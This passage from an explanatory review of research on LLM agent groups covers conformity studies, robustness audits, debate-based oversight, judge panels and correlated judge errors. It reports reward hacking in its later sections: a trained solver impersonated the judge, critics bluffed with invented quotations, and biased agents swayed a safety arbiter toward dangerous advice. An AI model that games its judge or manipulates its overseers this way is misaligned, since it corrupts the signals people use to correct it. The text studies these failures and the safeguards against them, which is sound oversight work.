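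The second experiment offers the best evidence that recognition affects behaviour. It tests a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, which predicts, for instance, that people become friends with their enemies' enemies. In the original version, the Llama 3 70B agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the new version, agents tended to stay friends with two agents who were enemies of each other. But the original prompt asked whether an opinion was positive or negative, while the new version used software to score the tone of the agent's description. Some of the difference between the versions may come from that change in measurement.

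The team concludes that reported effects "often vanish or reverse", but in their own figures most of the effects weakened and the remaining one survived. They chose five experiments that each broke at least one of two criteria, minimal control and unawareness, so the five aren't a fair sample of the field.

### Claims about people and claims about AI systems

The realism criterion is meant for the many researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people. Finding conformity among agents can't establish anything about human conformity without human data. But human data is irrelevant to the claim that GPT-4o agents abandon right answers when their peers disagree. The audit team says its principles don't apply to studies that are only about how a group of machines behaves. The profile criterion also matters less for such studies, since developers do run groups of identical copies.

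If an agent yields to a group because it recognises Asch's conformity experiment in the prompt, we can infer little from its behaviour about how people respond to groups. We can also infer little about how the same model will behave in a coding team, where nothing resembles the experiment.

An agent that recognizes Asch's experiment might follow the group, as many of his subjects did, or reject it because his majorities were wrong. Experiments with correct peers provide a partial check. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models changed wrong MMLU answers to match unanimous correct peers at a much higher rate than they changed right answers to match unanimous wrong peers. Models that treated every unanimous group as a trick would have rejected the corrections too, and models that imitated Asch's subjects would probably have followed right and wrong peers about equally.

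A more direct approach is to change an experiment so that its well-known result is no longer the sensible choice. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with 12 open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, both get nothing if the offer is rejected, yet people still tend to reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered game, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40.

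Only a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 switched from rejecting offers to accepting them at 40 points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. This is close to the human pattern, and it lost the model points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, which fits neither the incentives nor the human results. Asking these models to name the game could not have revealed these differences.

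Bin Tareaf also tested whether agents in a naming game agree only because they all see the names in the same order. When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models still reached a convention in every run, but took roughly 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as with a shared order. The eighth failed in one of three runs.

### When the format changes the result

Even a neutral prompt involves arbitrary choices, such as whether to describe an agent in a sentence or in a list. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these choices matter by having pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing.

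All the agents had the same strategic persona, with instructions to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was in plain prose, but changing it to a bullet list lowered this by 75.2 percentage points, to 23.0%. The same change lowered cooperation by 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated almost as often with a table as with prose, even though the table's wording was nearly the same as the list's, so slight differences in wording don't explain their drop.

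Against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27.1 points. The effect can grow between two agents because each reads the other's choices. If one defects in the first round, the other has a reason to defect in the second, and the first then sees that defection. This process is also more likely to start when there are more agents. If a change of format gives each agent a 10% chance of defecting in the first round, at least one does so in 19% of pairs and 52% of groups of seven. Yang's coupling gain measures one part of this process, the effect of one agent's opinion on its neighbour's.

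Interaction can also hide an agent's sensitivity to how its persona is formatted. Switching GPT-5.2's persona from prose to a table changed its cooperation by an average of 58.9 points against the simple programs, but by only 1.2 points when two agents played each other. Testing agents one at a time can therefore overestimate or underestimate how a group will respond.

Changing the persona format also affected a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation. With GPT-5.2, agents almost always took the same kind of action under both formats, such as replying or reposting, but they often chose a different agent to respond to. The prose format led to more contact between agents with different views. A network can therefore look more or less like an echo chamber depending on how the researchers formatted the personas.

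Such large effects of format may be unusual. Bin Tareaf found that changing form alone significantly affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing content did so in 56 of 111. Most comparisons had only ten runs per altered condition, so they could have missed small effects. Some effects of form were still large. For example, swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points.

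### What a robustness audit demands

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers test their conclusions in five steps:

1. State the claim and how widely it should hold.
2. List the choices that could affect it, separating those that ought to matter, such as who is connected to whom, from those that ought not to, such as bullets or prose.
3. Decide which alternatives to test, and what result would count as the claim surviving, before seeing any results.
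4. Report how much each alternative changes the outcome.
5. Classify the claim as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the implementation, or inconclusive.

They applied this to their own simulations. The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably depended on the implementation. The result for the claim that their social network produces echo chambers was inconclusive, because they hadn't specified how much clustering would count as an echo chamber.

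An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), addresses the objection that full audits require too many resources. An exploratory study needs only a few checks, while one meant to guide policy needs many. Researchers can start with the choices most likely to affect their claim and report which ones they left untested.

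Choosing those checks is hard. In the earlier paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no clear effect. In the later paper, making agents active more often strengthened the echo chamber, while showing them more posts had no clear effect. The first audit was therefore a poor guide to which settings would matter in the second, even though the same team used the same model.

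Among the conformity experiments, Bellina and colleagues' test of visible answers, with its 100 wordings, comes closest to this standard.

### A checklist for reading studies of agent groups

- Which models did the researchers test, and does the result hold for more than one?
- Did the peers respond to the agent, or did they follow a script? A claim about what groups do needs live peers.
- How often did agents change their answers when they reconsidered without peers?
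- Does the prompt ask for the behaviour that the researchers report?
- Could the tested model have recognised the experiment, and did anyone try a version in which the famous result would be the wrong choice?
- Does the result survive a new layout, a new wording and a different order of options?
- If the researchers coded the conversation, did people check the codes item by item?
- Is the claim about people or about AI systems? Only a claim about people needs human data.

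## What this means for oversight by debate

Most of the evidence so far comes from group debate. In an oversight debate, a debater that gives way loses, but group effects can still occur. The debaters may drift into agreement, the judge may respond to how a debater argues instead of what it shows, and several judges deciding together may sway one another. Assigning each debater a side limits the drift into agreement, but it does not stop judges from being swayed by a debater's style or by other judges.

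### Debaters that stop disagreeing

When models can choose their side in a debate, they tend to choose the one the judge already favours. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded how o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 145 moral and political questions. They then let each model pick a side to defend before a judge whose description suggested the opposite view. The models mostly picked the judge's side over their own. Two debaters that both did this would have defended the same side, so the experimenters gave the opponent the other one.

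The models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given earlier. This fits the hope behind oversight by debate that lying is harder than telling the truth, although these questions had no right answer. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments, it rated those the models had made against their own views as better written.

Assigned sides don't guarantee real opposition either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, largely the same team worried that debaters trained to be truthful would present the same position in different words, so they made each debater keep to a general line of argument. For example, a debater defending a false statement about American policy on supersonic passenger flights had to maintain throughout that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

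Rewards can also discourage debaters from agreeing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems. Some of its prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Conceding reduced its reward, so by the end it rarely did. It had also learned to object to ambiguous wording in the problems. The reward had therefore discouraged honest agreement as well as careless agreement.

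### Judges swayed by manner

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests whether a debater can win people over by its manner of arguing. Language models argued about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then regenerated one side's later speeches so that they were longer, were filled with jargon, included logical fallacies, or anchored the judge to information from early in the debate. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

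These changes shifted verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half the time would win about 59% of the time, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The researchers had kept only the altered debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of techniques selected for being persuasive, and a debater trained to win would also learn to use such techniques. Part of the effect may come from content, because the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason.

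Only 30% of the judges could say which side had the altered speeches. Those who could were less likely to have voted for that side (48%, compared with 63% of the other judges). But they answered this question after giving their verdict, and someone who has just voted against a side may be more willing to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier. Carro and colleagues' AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the debater that spoke second. A developer can avoid relying on either result by having the debaters write simultaneously and showing the judge the speeches in both orders.

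### One judge, before and after a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* also measured whether judges improve. The debates covered 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects such as nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it. About half of them started with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments.

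The rise in human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate. The reported percentages imply that 19 of the 54 who had been wrong switched to the true statement, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the false one. Random switching would have affected both groups at similar rates, so the debates must have helped people find the truth. Still, with only 92 judges, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

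Another 80 people talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement, whether true or false, and answered their questions. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Their final accuracy differed from the debate group's by only nine points, which could also be chance, so the improvement within the debate group is better evidence for debate.

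AI judges had mixed results. The table shows their accuracy when the prompt gave them no belief about the subject.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly misses significance (p = 0.068), and the model lost slightly more after one-sided advice, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so a debate could add little. They also ended with far higher scores than the people. The result therefore concerns how much debate helps each kind of judge and doesn't mean that people judge better.

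The researchers prompted the judge models to hold a true or a false belief about the subject, so that they would start with a view that debate could change. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 stayed close to 50%. The researchers had told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may simply have given more weight to the first instruction.

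### Judges that decide together

Voting helped the human judges, though the votes were simulated after the experiments. The researchers sorted 216 people from the debate and discussion experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined the answers each person had given before any discussion. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more of the 72 groups than the majority vote.

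Discussing a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy in the experiment with human discussion groups, which had 127 participants. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. They then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, after which 62.2% were right. The votes also included some of these participants' answers.

The researchers set up AI panels of three or seven judges and gave the judges conflicting beliefs, so that the side with the true belief had one more or one fewer member than the other. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others used judges drawn from GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, each with a demographic persona.

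No panel method significantly improved on the judges' accuracy before the debate. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8% with a majority vote, from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted vote, and from 51.1% to 50.0% with free discussion. These figures are close to 50% because half the panels had a majority with the false belief. Requiring the judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% just before the discussion to 44.0% after it. The loss came from panels in which most judges had the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

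Judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than judges in the majority. The next table separates minority judges that were right from those that were wrong, in panels that didn't have to reach a consensus.

| Panel | Right minority judges that gave way | Wrong minority judges that gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
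| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, minority judges abandoned the true answer more often than the false one, although in three-judge panels those defending the true answer were slightly more confident. The pattern reversed in the mixed panels. The difference between uniform and mixed panels is significant with seven judges but not with three. The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have committed more firmly to the false beliefs than to the true ones, which would make the uniform panels weaker evidence about persuasion.

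Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. About half of this gain recovered accuracy lost during the debate, since these panels had started at 61.3%. The mixed panels also differed from the uniform ones in their personas, so the researchers can't attribute the benefit to the variety of models alone. They did not test voting in mixed panels.

### Why five judges may be worth little more than one

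Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for this. Suppose that each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *ε*, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the share of judges that are wrong is

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

Take five judges that are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are uncorrelated, the variance is

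0.2 × 0.8 × 1 / 5 = 0.032

If the correlation is 0.6, it is

0.2 × 0.8 × (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.109

The variance is 0.16 for a single judge. With five uncorrelated judges it would fall by a factor of five, but with the correlated judges it falls by a factor of only about 1.5, so they are equivalent to about one and a half independent judges. Adding more judges would barely help, because with this correlation the variance can't fall below 0.096 (0.6 × 0.16).

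How often the majority is wrong depends on how the judges' mistakes overlap, so the formula alone doesn't determine it. In one simple pattern that produces a correlation of 0.6, all five judges share a single judgment on 60% of questions and judge independently on the rest. The shared judgment is wrong 20% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, this pattern gives the following results.

| Correlation | Majority is wrong | Verdict is right when all five agree |
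|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 14.3% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 80.0% |

A unanimous verdict from independent judges is almost certainly correct, but when the correlation between judges is 0.6, a unanimous verdict is only slightly more reliable than one judge's verdict.

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small open-weight models as judges of whether a solution was correct. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. They then formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the five best models, and the best jury scored 89.61%. They attribute the tiny gain to shared mistakes, even though each jury combined different models. The judges could see the correct answer, so they mostly had to compare the solution with it. Some of the shared mistakes may also be errors by the software that graded the verdicts, since it could misread an unusually formatted answer.

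The judges did worse when they could criticise one another's verdicts. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% after discussion, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. The best panel of different models ended 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports the opposite result on a different task, in which judges looked for errors in the individual steps of a model's reasoning. Three separate runs of one model discussed their findings, with the same model as moderator, and their consensus scored well above any single run. The improvement came from catching more of the real errors. Separate runs can notice different errors, so a discussion may combine them in a way that a single yes-or-no verdict doesn't allow. How well the panel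 could do still depended on the model's strength.

### A safety panel under social pressure

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, tested how a biased discussion affects the judge that reads it. In each of 100 cases, five agents discussed a question for which a web search had returned both safe and dangerous advice. An arbiter, serving as the judge, then read the evidence and the discussion and chose an answer. The experimenters kept the evidence for each case fixed and varied which agents promoted the dangerous advice and how those agents appeared. The table shows how often the arbiter adopted the dangerous advice when all the agents ran on a DeepSeek chat model.

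| Condition | Ordinary panel | Panel with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status, balanced evidence | 0% | 0% |
| One agent of five promotes the dangerous advice | 0% | 0% |
| Three agents of five promote it | 100% | 2% |
| An agent promoting it has a senior title | 86% | 0% |
| An agent opposing it has a senior title | 0% | 0% |
| Agents promoting it sound certain, the others hedge | 100% | 0% |
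| Both sides express measured confidence | 6% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B also adopted the dangerous advice every time a majority promoted it, and Qwen-Plus did so in 77% of cases. These results show that an arbiter with all the evidence can still follow the larger, more senior or more certain side. They don't measure how often agents would take up dangerous advice by themselves, because the experimenters told the unsafe agents what to argue.

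Under the safeguards, the arbiter first decides from the evidence alone. The software then strips the discussion of names, titles, expressions of certainty and claims about how many agents agree. Finally, the arbiter reads what is left and may change its decision only if the discussion contains relevant evidence it had overlooked.

Mao and colleagues also removed the steps one at a time. With an unsafe majority, the arbiter adopted the dangerous advice in 16% of cases without the private decision and 4% without the masking. With all the safeguards in place, the rate was 5% in this test and 2% in the main one. This suggests that masking adds little once the arbiter has made its private decision, but given the variation between tests, the 4% doesn't mean that masking did harm.

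A model that read the evidence without a panel never adopted the dangerous advice. The panel therefore had no mistakes to correct in this test, and even with every safeguard it did no better than no discussion. The safeguards prevent harm, but we don't know how much useful correction they would also block.

### A critic can help a weaker judge

The strongest favourable evidence comes from tasks where a judge can check the claims it is given. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual puzzles. A second copy of the model acted as a critic, stating whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic. Developers could use such labels as rewards to train the stronger model.

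The researchers scored the judge's labels by macro-F1, the average of one score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. Each score combines the share of those solutions that the judge found with the share of its labels that were correct. A judge can't get a high score by approving everything.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
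| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are significant, although the one for Qwen3.5-122B shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. This matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to keep giving them.

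Elasky and colleagues found that the pairings that gained from debate differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the pairings that didn't gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B, as judge, had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said. This looks like the deference seen in group debate. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two differences always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

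Critics were free to agree with the solver, so the agents could again drift into agreement. Most of the critics' mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions, but they still caught more errors than the judges did alone. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

### Training with debate

A model trained for long enough against an AI judge may learn to score highly without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a judge that never changed. They used the correct answers only to measure the outcome.

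For each solution, the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. In ordinary training, the solver's reward, *r*, was the share of verdicts in its favour. In debate training, the same model also learned to play a critic. The judge read the critique before deciding, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*.

Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The solver learned to write text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so about 90% of the time when it was 30% of the way through its training. With a critic, this behaviour did not develop, and the judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the truth. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and then held instead of falling. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

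(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer in real use would have no answer key, and so couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, right or wrong. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters would normally learn to exploit the judge if there were no such restrictions. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and others, where critics learned to win with spurious objections.

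When the experimenters weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic often bluffed, even inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level that the normal judge reached without a reply. A reply made no difference with the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' result on further rounds.

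All of this concerns mathematics problems with a definite final answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to recognise in subjects where nobody can check the result.

### Design choices and what they cost

The precaution that takes the least extra computation is a private first ballot. Each judge records a verdict before reading what the other judges think. A judge that can assess the evidence by itself also records one before the debate. In Mao and colleagues' test, this step helped more than masking. It requires one extra model call per judge. It may also make judges stick with a mistake, since Hussain and Nielbo found that most ways of helping a model resist wrong peers also made it reject corrections. If judges could never change their first verdicts, group pressure would have no effect on them, but neither would the discussion.

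For a yes-or-no verdict, counting judges' independent votes is a better default than asking them to agree. Voting did best among the human panels, and forced consensus did worst among the AI panels. But voting alone loses any benefit of discussion, which *Reasoning Jury* suggests is considerable when judges must find errors in a long piece of reasoning. A developer can collect votes first, then let the judges talk, and keep the discussion step only if it improves accuracy on questions with known answers.

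Building a panel from different models should make shared mistakes less common, but Laddha and colleagues' juries show that it may not make them rare. The correlation has to be measured on questions with known answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes tests of this kind for juries built from one model and from several. Variety can also mean adding weaker judges. Suppose a judge that is wrong 10% of the time is joined by two that are wrong 30% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, the majority is wrong

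(2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7) + (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 13.2%

of the time, so the first judge would do better alone.

Software can easily strip names, titles and model families from the text. This removes the cues behind the identity effects seen in group debate, though a model may still recognise a writing style or respond to a confident tone. It also discards useful information when a title reflects a proven record. The judge still needs to know which role produced each message. Kenton and colleagues' solver impersonated the judge inside its own answer, so the software should mark where each message begins and ends.

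Developers should also record how many verdicts change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, because the net change can hide both. In the human discussion groups, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but the percentages imply that seven people dropped the true statement and six adopted it. Counting such changes requires known answers, so developers have to mix test questions into the real work or pay experts to check a sample. On questions that nobody can check, developers can record only that judges changed their minds.

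Consensus alone is weak evidence. Five judges may agree because each found the same flaw, because they are copies with the same blind spot, or because four of them followed the first. Their first ballots can rule out the last explanation, and a measured correlation between their errors shows how much weight to give the second. Without either, a unanimous verdict may be worth little more than one judge's opinion.
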